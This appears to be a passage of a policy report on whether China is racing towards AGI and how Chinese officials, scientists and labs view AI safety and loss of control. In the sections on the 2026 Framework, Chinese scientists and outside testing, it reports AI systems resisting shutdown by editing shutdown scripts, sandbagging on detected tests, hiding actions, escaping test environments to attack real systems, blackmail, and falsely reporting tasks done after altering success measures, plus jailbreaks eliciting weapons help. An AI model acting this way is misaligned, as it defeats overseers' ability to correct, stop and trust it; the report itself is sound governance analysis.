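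American officials describe losing as much more final. TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thompson interviewed, says Bessent reasons that a China with superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient.

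### American speed and Chinese haste

Tang seems to expect American labs to move fast. In his letter, he guessed that American companies are building clusters of one or two million chips so that models can train themselves. Supporters of the racing argument also have to believe that nothing China does would slow the Americans down. The lab leaders' public remarks don't show whether they believe this.

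Chinese officials distrust American calls to slow down. After Amodei's essay in September, a foreign ministry spokesman described such calls as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival, according to Mint. The same day, Trump posted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead, which is unlikely to have reassured Beijing. Yet China also presents cooperation as possible. In CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that the two countries should work on safety standards, crisis communication and confidence-building even while they compete. Xiao wrote this for a platform of the state-run China Daily, so it is better evidence of how China wants foreigners to see its policy than of what officials expect from Washington.

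On CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries is many Americans' assumption that China will not slow down.

There is hardly any evidence that people in China think speed makes the world safer. Tang links safety to openness, writing that genuine security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, according to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*. Chen called innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline, and Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference in July that the steed of AI should gallop with both speed and stability. Both men talk as though China can have speed and safety together, whereas a supporter of racing admits that haste is risky and recommends it anyway. Regulators have at times preferred delay. Baidu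 demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for a licence to offer it to the public.

| Premise | US labs | Chinese labs | US government | Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is near | Widely held, often with dates | Many expect AGI, few give dates | Divided | No sign of a short timeline |
| The first gains a decisive advantage | Anthropic has come close to saying so | Mostly the opposite: followers catch up | Bessent says so | AI is strategic, but no claim of lasting dominance |
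| A rival's victory would be catastrophic | Amodei says so of China | Evidence missing | Bessent says so | Fears American pressure and subversion, with or without AGI |
| The rival won't slow down | Long assumed; Amodei now hopes for coordination | Evidence missing | Often assumed | Distrusts American calls to slow down |
| Speed lowers the total danger | Divided; Amodei now wants a slower pace | Evidence missing | Evidence thin; officials talk mainly about winning | Evidence missing |

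Three of the five cells for Chinese labs are blank, and the evidence in the cell on decisive advantage mostly contradicts that premise. The evidence gives no reason to think that any Chinese lab leader privately accepts the whole argument, though it doesn't rule this out.

### Catching up

Catch-up competition can be hard to tell apart from racing, and Tang has made statements that a believer in the racing argument could also have made. He wrote in his letter that his company's founding principle was that AI should serve national strategic purposes, and he started the company with state backing. In an earlier remark quoted by ChinaTalk, he said Zhipu aimed "to lead the world".

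However, Tang has also released GLM-5.2, Zhipu's most advanced model at the time, for anyone, including Americans, to download and sell. Someone who dreaded an American victory would be unlikely to give American labs his best work, although those labs already had better models, so China lost little by releasing it. A patriot who wants China to be strong and admired in AI could act as Tang does without fearing that an American AGI would end China's independence.

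DeepSeek's plans are similarly ambiguous. Semafor reported in a June 2026 brief that the company hopes to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in developing AGI. The goal is ambitious, but AGI development can have several driving forces, and a company that thought only the winner mattered would probably aim to be first.

If the Chinese state is racing, the best evidence is its response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds security flaws automatically. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Beijing reacted with alarm in 2026 and pushed Chinese companies to match the model. Zhipu claimed in August that it had done so. The report doesn't describe how officials pushed companies or what they offered. In September, Chen named Mythos and an OpenAI cybersecurity model as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to The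 New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*.

A government could want a tool like this without having a theory of AGI. If an American model can find the flaws in Chinese power stations and banks, Chinese defenders will want to find them first. This is a narrow version of the claim that speed lowers danger, and it may well be correct. But the danger here is hacking, and an equally good model would be enough to deal with it, whereas under the racing argument China would need to get ahead. A government that held the racing argument would also have wanted to match Mythos at once, so the episode fits either explanation.

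### The case that China isn't racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge University, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made the best-known sceptical case in The Wire China in September 2025. They argued that the race to AGI is among American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. Most of China's influential policy advisers, they wrote, doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. The leadership hasn't made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. China's leaders wanted AI mainly to help the economy move away from cheap exports.

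Transformer's account of how the race story spread draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. One of its examples is OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration on AI policy, which mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every proposal, even looser copyright rules. This is good evidence that American companies find the story useful, but it doesn't show whether China is racing, because companies can also exploit a real threat.

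Sheehan told Thompson that AI is by far the technology Chinese leaders care about most, but that they see it as a way to improve many industries. In the United States, people immediately ask whether every new result or accident means AGI is close. He says China's leaders don't interpret the same events that way.

AI Plus supports him. The 2025 blueprint covers science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government services and international cooperation, with items ranging from smart homes and elderly care to disaster response. However, the science section includes automated research and engineering, and a government that wanted recursive self-improvement could fund a lot of it under that heading.

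Chan adds three tests of conduct, which are useful because they don't depend on official wording. If Beijing were sprinting to AGI, he argues, it would:

- import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could get;
- take over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent to concentrate computing power;
- make labs keep their best models closed.

When he wrote in February 2026, it was doing none of these things.

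### The case that it might be

ChinaTalk's believer answers that China has been preparing at least since its 2017 plan. Within weeks of DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Liang Wenfeng had met Xi and the premier. Also in January, the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years, and Alibaba later promised $52 billion over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure. The believer adds that China would have built giant clusters too if American export controls had not kept it from getting the best chips.

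The sceptic divides the totals by the number of years. The bank's programme comes to $28 billion a year, spread over chips, robots, new materials and much else, compared with an intended $100 billion a year for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Alibaba's plan comes to about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone spent $77.8 billion in 2024. The industry ministry had a funding round for "AGI", but its projects called for data centres with just 1,024 chips, about 1 percent of the size of a large American cluster. He also disputes the excuse that chips were scarce, because China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 and scattered them among many small clusters. He argues that anyone who really believed AGI was imminent would have gathered the chips together.

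ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the better case, especially about the government. It also objected to the question, because "China" includes founders who dream of AGI, officials who want practical results and investors who keep changing their minds.

Martin Chorzempa thinks most people underestimate how seriously Chinese firms take AGI, but he does not contradict the sceptics about the racing argument. His evidence is about companies, such as earnings calls on which labs talk about recursive self-improvement, so someone could agree with him about the labs and with Sheehan about the leadership. He also describes the labs as fast followers, and a lab that is content to follow has rejected the idea that the first to reach AGI wins everything.

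### Evidence from 2026

ChinaTalk said in 2025 that it would reconsider its view if the government or major investors began to centralise resources and changed their tone in public. Investors' behaviour has clearly changed. In early 2025 no major Chinese AI start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, leaving aside DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. By July 2026 Zhipu's shares were worth HK$731 billion, or over $90 billion. The sceptic's claim that nobody in China would invest heavily in a company aiming at AGI is therefore out of date, though many of those investors may have been attracted by Zhipu's rapidly growing sales of coding tools rather than by its pursuit of AGI.

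The results of Chan's three tests are more mixed:

| Sign of a state race | What happened by autumn 2026 | How it bears on the sceptical view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importing every available chip | Beijing limited imports of the H200 after Washington relaxed its controls | Supports it |
| Centralising computing power | The new Five-Year Plan gives central planners more say over where data centres go | Mostly supports it |
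| Closing the best models | Beijing reportedly considered limits on foreign access to advanced models | Weakens it somewhat |

Beijing's chip limits are the strongest evidence for the sceptics. According to Brookings, Beijing accepted slower AI progress now to protect China's own chip industry and become independent later. A government that expected AGI to decide the outcome within three years would be unlikely to do that, but one that expected a 15-year race might. The limits are therefore stronger evidence against a belief in short timelines than against rivalry in general.

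The Five-Year Plan calls on officials to coordinate the construction of computing infrastructure. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert commentary from Stanford University, interprets this as an attempt to stop local governments from wasting money on unneeded data centres. Deciding where companies may build also gives the state much less control than taking over their chips would.

The press reports that Beijing was considering restrictions on releasing models are harder to dismiss. Heads of Chinese labs said at the time, at the Shanghai conference in July, that they had felt no government pressure to stop releasing their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). If Beijing does restrict releases, the reason may be concern about hacking by models like Mythos rather than about AGI, because giving strangers a model that can break into computer systems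 is dangerous whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

Chen's article is weaker evidence of a new official attitude than the headlines suggested. Xi had already described AI as a strategic technology, and Gao had written about great-power competition 18 months earlier. A minister of state security can also be expected to describe a technology in terms of threats and rivals. Chen did call for mobilising resources nationwide, which the sceptics should take seriously, but in the same passage he called for an approach focused on applications.

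Thompson writes that experts who once insisted that China wasn't serious about AGI have become less certain, partly because of the leaked DeepSeek transcript. They should be less certain about the labs' ambitions, but the evidence about the government has changed much less. The evidence on whether people in China accept the racing argument has hardly changed, since neither Liang's remarks nor Tang's letter suggests that an American AGI would be a disaster.

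### Where China's sense of rivalry comes from

The racing argument as a whole doesn't seem to have taken hold in China, but parts of it have, and they probably have different origins.

China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI came five years before the export controls, so the controls can't have created that ambition. Chan dates the plan to the aftermath of AlphaGo's victory over the world's best Go player, which would make the ambition partly a reaction to a Western achievement. But the government had long wanted to catch up with richer countries, and that could have led to much the same plan without AlphaGo.

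Chen's complaints about technology controls and closed ecosystems look like a reaction to what Washington and the American labs do. Anthropic, for instance, bans Chinese developers from using its products. The response to Mythos is an even clearer case, because there was nothing to match until Anthropic built it. But such reactions may outlast their cause. When Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, Beijing did not rush to buy. Any country that has been cut off once has to assume it could happen again, so lifting the remaining controls might do little to reduce China's desire for self-reliance.

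Tang's calculation is the best-documented case of a Western idea being taken up in China, because both the source and the recipient are known. Tang took from DeepMind an argument about how AGI could turn into superintelligence. There is no sign that he also adopted the American conclusion that the wrong country must not get there first. He and his colleagues could hardly have missed that conclusion, since Amodei and Aschenbrenner published it in widely read essays and at least one engineer at a large Chinese company debates on LessWrong. They therefore appear to have accepted DeepMind's argument without accepting the American conclusion.

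Their own experience may explain why. Someone who watched Chinese companies overtake foreign ones in electric cars and mobile payments has good reason to doubt that coming second is fatal, and could have reached this view without American influence. The belief is also comforting for people who are half a year behind. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk offers a similar explanation for the Americans, which he calls "sort of a hot take". He thinks the people building AI in the West grew up on science fiction about life after AGI and believe they are building the future they read about.

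American statements about a race could still lead people in China to believe in one. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai around the time of the plan's release complained that it made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. For this reason, Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that the story of a race will become self-fulfilling.

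Chinese officials wouldn't have to accept the racing argument for that to happen. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, but he thinks the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real. In the two-player illustration, the calmer player preferred to be careful and went fast only because its rival did. A government in that position would hurry its labs along, restrict its best models and talk about strategic rivalry. Observers in Washington would find it very hard to tell it apart from a government that believed every premise of the racing argument.

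## What Chinese labs and regulators believe and do about safety

A government can hurry its AI industry along and still fear what the industry might build. Chinese officials now talk about AI escaping human control. They also talk about hackers, deepfakes and job losses, and *anquan* covers protection against all of these. Three concerns are easy to mix up:

- Loss of control: an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it.
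- Misuse: people use AI to break into computer networks or to make biological or chemical weapons.
- Political and social stability: AI spreads forbidden content, makes people dependent on chatbots, or puts so many out of work that public order suffers.

Developers test for each risk differently. They might check for loss of control by ordering a model to shut down and seeing whether it obeys, for misuse by asking it for help making a dangerous virus, and for political risk by asking it about Taiwan. The tests that a company runs or a regulator requires are therefore better evidence of what worries them than the word they use.

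### Three editions of the official framework

China's fullest official account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a national standards committee, has published an edition every September since 2024, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) classifies the Framework as non-binding guidance. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, compares the first two editions. The third edition is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

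| Edition | Loss of control | How real the danger is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control | Nobody can rule it out |
| 2025 | AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence before it gathers resources and seeks power; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | A sharper scenario, still in the future |
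| 2026 | AI is beginning to improve itself, and runaway agents are a "prominent" risk | Partly present, with reported incidents |

The 2026 preface says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. A box later in the document describes behaviour that developers did not intend. One model kept working after its user told it to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Other models recognised a test and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Others broke out of a test environment and into real systems elsewhere to get a better score.

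The drafters credit these cases to industry reports and name no company. The last case closely matches an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Chinese regulators and American researchers thus seem to agree partly because they are reasoning from some of the same incidents.

The box is in a chapter on technical faults, which lists disobedient models alongside made-up answers. Escape from human control appears again among AI's wider effects on society. The drafters apparently see disobedience partly as a defect for engineers to repair, a calmer view than that in most American warnings.

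They also call innovation the first priority, and they list foreign export controls as a safety risk because the controls could cut off supplies of chips and software. They group this risk with that of a model resisting shutdown, which few Western safety researchers would do.

The rules that companies must obey mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, according to Zhang and colleagues, who want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks too. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. To pass, they must show, among other things, that the model upholds core socialist values.

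This may be changing for agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning body and the industry ministry issued guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers have to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. According to The Standard's version of the Reuters report, China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

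### Xi's statement and the Party press

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Sheehan found the same wording in ethical norms that a science ministry committee issued in September 2021, and in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi introduced in October 2023. The phrase is more than a year older than ChatGPT, so it can't have come from alarm at chatbots. When Xi repeats it, officials know they are allowed to work on keeping AI under human control, but the repetition doesn't show that he grew more worried in 2026.

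Xi also asked for close attention to AI's "intrinsic and derivative" risks. The Chinese word for "derivative" (衍生) is nearly as ambiguous as *anquan*. In the 2026 Framework it covers AI's impact on social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, as well as possible escape from human control, so Xi could equally have been warning about unemployment or runaway AI. English versions add to the ambiguity by translating the word sometimes as "derivative" and sometimes as "secondary".

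Two commentaries in Party media, published five days apart, emphasised different AI dangers. On 19 July, a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal, discussed Xi's speech and gave biased algorithms, information bubbles and data abuse as examples of emerging risks. OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 24 July, a second commentary on the site, under the name Zhong Yan, began with the attack and argued that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk.

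Zhong drew heavily on Western sources. He retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because nobody gave it any other goal. He also cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI and puts the chance of complete loss of control at 10 to 20 percent. Hinton had given that figure at the same Shanghai conference a year earlier. But Zhong drew a more local conclusion, blaming the incident on America's market-led approach and its neglect of safety.

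Website commentaries carry less authority than a leader's speech or an article in the journal itself. They are better evidence of what the Party lets people say than of what the leadership has decided. The range of permitted views is now wide. In November Guangming Daily printed an essay by Fan Yaolin, a researcher at an industry ministry centre, who argued that society needs AGI only if people can govern it. He doubted that developers could build first and add guardrails later, because a model that detects monitoring may disguise its behaviour.

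The foreign ministry has carefully separated the danger of AI from the American proposals for dealing with it. The day after its spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed Amodei's call for a slower pace, he urged stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). These positions are consistent, since Beijing can believe both that AI might escape human control and that Amodei's plan would keep American labs ahead.

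### What senior scientists say

Chinese scientists discussed loss of control over AI years before the regulator did. This matters more than it would in the United States because, as Sheehan points out, academics in China fill the government's advisory bodies and business leaders say less about policy.

Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, has taken the strongest public position. In October 2023 he and the policy scholar Xue Lan wrote a paper with Hinton and others. They warned that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

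*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows three others through a decade of speeches and papers, and finds them worried about different things:

- Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 that machines might surpass the human brain. He has kept expecting AGI around 2045. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. He has since said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear.
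- Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a line plotting one against the other would rise at 45 degrees.
- Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of machines only once these rivalled human intelligence, and had instead lost it while the machines were still crude. At the time he worried about fraud with deepfakes and dismissed the idea that people would use AI to make weapons.

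Zhou, Huang and Zhang act on these statements to varying degrees. Zhou's laboratory produces some of China's best tests for dangerous capabilities, but one of its flagship "safe by design" models uses a fairly standard training process. Huang's academy has not produced much safety research. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a reason to stress the danger.

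The scientists are unlikely to be performing for foreigners. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that many of the speeches were in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, and that nobody promoted them abroad. Some speakers may still want to be seen as part of a global class of far-sighted thinkers. According to the essay, this is most likely for those who took up the subject recently and have little to say about it.

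More recent statements draw on how AI agents have behaved. Fang Binxing, a network-security engineer best known for helping to build China's internet censorship system, discussed the risk in a lecture on 20 November 2026, reported by Guangming Online. He said there is no evidence that AI is conscious, and that it doesn't need to be conscious to resist human control. In his view, an agent that plans for itself and gives more weight to its goal than to its constraints will treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to get round it. He blames reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for results, because the model may learn to treat rules as obstacles too.

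Earlier Chinese texts had tied the danger to consciousness. A 2021 paper on AGI risk, co-written by Huang, named "uncontrollability of consciousness" as one of three sources of that risk, and the 2024 Framework mentioned self-awareness. Fang's version is much closer to the argument Western safety researchers usually make. He may have taken it from them or reached the same conclusion from the same incidents, since his examples included OpenAI's escaped agents and an experiment in which an AI agent blackmailed people.

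Fang proposed four limits:

- AI may plan, but may not rewrite its ultimate goals.
- It may improve itself, but may not approve its own improvements.
- It may use resources, but may not set up a loop that keeps acquiring more of them.
- It may use tools, but may not extend its own permissions.

*当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a July essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, proposes a similar plan for self-improving AI. It criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for basing their proposals on how capable or dangerous a model is. It would instead divide the self-improvement loop so that no single system could propose a change, make it and judge the result. Developing AI that runs the whole loop, the essay's most advanced category, would in principle be illegal without supervision. The essay traces the concept of self-improvement to Western thinkers (Jack Good, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom),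 but its plan seems to be at least partly its own.

Some Chinese researchers now have evidence of safety problems from their own work. In an interview by 张 (2026), *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*, Ma Xingjun of Fudan University said that AI in his self-improvement experiments sometimes reported a task as finished when it had changed the measure of success. Ma thinks that talk of AI doomsday is exaggerated and that AI is still essentially a tool, but also that safety has to advance alongside capability. Because he saw models cheat in his own experiments, his views on safety are more likely to have developed independently than those of researchers who cite Hinton.

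### What the companies promise and what they publish

Zhipu was the first Chinese company to make international promises about severe risks. In March 2024 its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement by Chinese and Western scientists on red lines that AI development should not cross. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which leading developers pledged to put safeguards on their large models. Two years after that, Tang Jie promised billions for safety.

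Most of the others signed the joint pledge of December 2024, under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. The 17 signatories promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and fix weaknesses promptly. Five more companies signed a revised version in July 2025. Its signatories promised to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

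Little is public about which safety tests the companies have run. DeepSeek has reportedly checked its models for the ability to copy themselves and to mount cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results. The material the labs do publish is general and doesn't show how hard the tests were or whether the models passed. Mint reports that DeepSeek describes safety assessments and red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) throughout development. The company advises people who use its agents to restrict the agents' permissions and require human approval for significant steps. Alibaba's Qwen team has principles on reliability, privacy and human oversight, and Tencent has a framework covering data, algorithms and operations.

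Outside testers have found safety problems in Chinese models. Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. In August 2026, Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. Controlled experiments on models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek have produced deception, false claims of finished work and attempts to evade restrictions. Chinese labs therefore no longer need to rely on American incidents for evidence that agents can misbehave.

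State-linked institutes do some of the testing that companies don't publish. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two high risk. It measured, among other things, how often an amateur could get a model to produce complete attack code.

The lack of published results is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it since 1 January 2026, so the law now requires some of American labs' openness. Chinese labs have no such duty, and a company that announced a dangerous result might attract unwelcome attention from its regulator. On the other hand, most Chinese labs release open-weight models, which can't be withdrawn once released. The 2026 Framework warns that users can strip the safeguards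 from such models and that developers can't update every copy. A lab that takes catastrophic misuse seriously therefore has more reason to test an open model before release than a closed one.

### Chinese and European commitments, clause by clause

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as a template for developers to adopt. The European Union issued its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI the same month. Zhang and colleagues describe both documents and quote the industry pledge of December 2024.

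| Subject | Chinese industry pledge | Shanghai–Concordia framework | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Force | Voluntary, 17 companies at first | Voluntary model for others | Voluntary, but one way to show compliance with binding law |
| Before release | "Conduct safety assessments" | Predict capabilities before development, assess before deployment | Adopt a safety framework before selling the model |
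| After release | Continuous testing throughout the model's life | Monitoring after deployment | Lighter evaluations at set trigger points |
| Dangers | "Security vulnerabilities and other risks" | Cyberattack, biological threats and loss of control, among others | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack; loss of control; cyberattack; harmful manipulation |
| Thresholds | None in the quoted clauses | Yellow lines as early warnings, red lines as limits | Risk tiers, at least one beyond any current model |
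| Response | "Timely measures for remediation" | More safeguards at yellow, possible limits on development or release at red | Safeguards tied to the tiers; reports within two days if critical infrastructure suffers irreversible disruption |

The industry pledge came out seven months before the European code, so it can't have been copied from the finished code. Both include testing before and after release, but any quality manager would think of that, so the overlap doesn't point to copying either. The pledge also includes "alignment checks", a more specialised phrase from AI research that suggests at least a shared vocabulary.

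The Shanghai–Concordia framework contains much better clues to its origins. It prescribes two sets of test questions for measuring biological risk, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, both of which American organisations developed. Someone starting only from the idea that AI might help make a pathogen would be unlikely to choose the same two tests. Leading Western companies were also already using the framework's overall design, in which a developer names a dangerous capability and decides in advance what to do when a model reaches it. The European drafters could draw on the same company policies, so a common source best explains the resemblance between the two documents.

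Zhang and colleagues write that other jurisdictions are "independently" reaching conclusions similar to China's. They may have come to the same worry independently, but it seems unlikely that they came to the same method that way. Borrowing a method is also weak evidence of sincerity, because a laboratory that fears engineered viruses and one that only wants to look responsible would both sensibly use the best test available.

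The clauses differ most in precision. The pledge the companies signed is vague about dangers and thresholds, while the document that specifies both came from a state-backed laboratory and a safety organisation.

### How far Chinese and Western concerns agree

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and other analysts saw "a surprising consensus" in the industry pledge. The China Media Project replied partly by citing the questions Chinese models have to answer safely. One sample set, produced partly by a body that helped draft the official standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as harmful to national unity.

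The China Media Project then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and instead described the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's model named some but added praise for official policy. Zhipu was giving its users the Party's line the year after it signed the Seoul commitments, which promised foreigners protection against dangerous AI.

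That shows what Chinese regulation rewards, but it doesn't refute Singer, since a company or a regulator can have both concerns. The CAC, for example, issued the content standards and also guided the Framework on loss of control. The China Media Project has a stronger case about priorities, because a chatbot must pass content tests before it can launch, while the Framework only offers advice.

Singer's later work is more guarded about the government. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. They think its leading experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophe, but that the government backs it mainly to take part in international discussions. They found few signs that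 the association tests models itself.

Chan, by contrast, argues that China has its own worries, chiefly deepfakes of leaders, forbidden remarks about Tiananmen, dependence on chatbots and anything that could start a mass movement. He writes that Chinese companies are working on recursive self-improvement but expect it to take off only in the distant future, because they have little computing power and are progressing more slowly. The engineers who told the Wall Street Journal that catastrophe felt remote gave much the same reason. Chan finds two exceptions, cyberattacks and runaway agents, which officials began to take more seriously in 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face.

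Brian Tse of Concordia AI describes a milder difference, telling Reuters (in the version CNA carried) that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. Both can be right, since Tse is describing experts and Chan is mainly describing politicians and founders.

A New York Times article by Lily Kuo, republished by The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), contrasts Silicon Valley's fear of an unstoppable AI with Beijing's simple response, which is to pull the plug, black out the internet and arrest those responsible. The Straits Times' automated summary adds a cultural explanation, that Chinese tradition sees AI as part of nature while the West expects an apocalypse. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di similarly likens America's pursuit of superintelligence to a quest for divine enlightenment.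 Di is more worried about unemployment and inequality.

The cultural explanation is weak. Culture changes slowly, but China's official texts went from treating the risk as a remote possibility to describing reported incidents in two years. Culture also can't easily explain why Yao signed a warning about extinction while Ma, who is also in China, finds such talk exaggerated. Confidence that AI can be switched off has more to do with state power than tradition, and it may be misplaced, because officials can shut down a data centre in Guizhou but not a copy of an open-weight model downloaded in Brazil.

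Each account implies something different about what should have happened by late 2026:

| Account | What it predicts | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singer: developers agree on safeguards | Chinese labs would publish thresholds and test results | More promises, few published results |
| China Media Project: political security comes first | Compulsory tests would stay focused on content | Mostly correct, though a compulsory agent standard is on the way |
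| Chan: different worries | Officials would respond to hacking and escaped agents and pay little attention to superintelligence | Correct about the response, but the 2026 Framework also takes up self-improvement |
| Engineers: the technology is immature | Concern would grow as Chinese models improved | Consistent so far, but foreign incidents could explain it too |
| Culture: China doesn't expect an AI apocalypse | Attitudes would change slowly and vary little | Official texts changed quickly and scientists disagree |

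Chan's account fits the evidence best, provided it allows for change. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that leave their test environments and attack real systems. This had just happened to an American company, and Chan would expect a Chinese regulator to notice that kind of danger first.

The agent standard will be a harder test because companies will have to obey it. If it requires developers to prove that an agent stops when told to, and keeps agents that fail off the market, the China Media Project's ranking of priorities would need revising, at least for agents. If it deals mainly with data leaks and forbidden content, the warnings about loss of control will have affected Chinese officials' statements more than their requirements for companies.

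## How ideas about AGI and safety travel between the two countries

Different American ideas about AI reach China by different routes. Technical methods come through people, papers and products. Some returning researchers have brought an ambition to build AGI, which has probably also spread through American texts. Concern about losing control of AI has come mostly through papers and meetings between scientists, and there is little sign of it among the star researchers Chinese labs hire from Silicon Valley. American timelines for AGI hardly seem to have spread to China at all. Far fewer ideas move from China to the United States, and most of those are technical.

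### Researchers who changed countries

CNBC argued in June 2026 that Chinese companies hiring from Silicon Valley are "increasingly bringing the U.S. vision with them", meaning the pursuit of AGI (reproduced in Awesome Capital's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees*, 2026). Its report covers some of the job moves below. Others appear in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, in Yu (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent*, and in TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026).

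| Researcher | Earlier career | Position in China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yang Zhilin | Tsinghua, a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, Google Brain, Meta AI | Co-founded Moonshot in 2023 |
| Wu Yonghui | Vice-president of research at Google DeepMind | Heads research at ByteDance's Seed team since February 2025 |
| Yao Shunyu | Tsinghua, Princeton, OpenAI from 2024 | Tencent's chief AI scientist since December 2025 |
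| Yonglong Tian | OpenAI | Heads Tencent's work on multimodal models since September 2026 |

Yao is the best evidence for CNBC's argument. At a Tencent event in June 2026, he said his personal goal was to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China. In the transcript published in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey*, he says such an organisation needs solid foundations, good products and exploration of new research directions. He thought China did too little exploring and hoped to bring more of that spirit to Tencent. He did not list safety among the organisation's needs, although he came from a lab with many safety researchers.

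Yao may instead have joined OpenAI because he already wanted AGI. He was building general-purpose agents before he went there, and had devised ReAct, a method that lets a language model alternate between reasoning in words and taking actions such as running a search.

Yang's case is harder to interpret because he could have picked up the goal in either country. He worked at Google and Meta, but he also contributed to Pangu and Wudao, two of China's earliest large models. In spring 2026, technicians at his company told Western visitors that AI safety research was "overrated", according to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*. They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence when they had so few chips. If Yang brought home any worry about loss of control, it doesn't seem to have spread to them. Wu almost certainly took technical knowledge to ByteDance, but his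 move there doesn't show what he believes about AGI.

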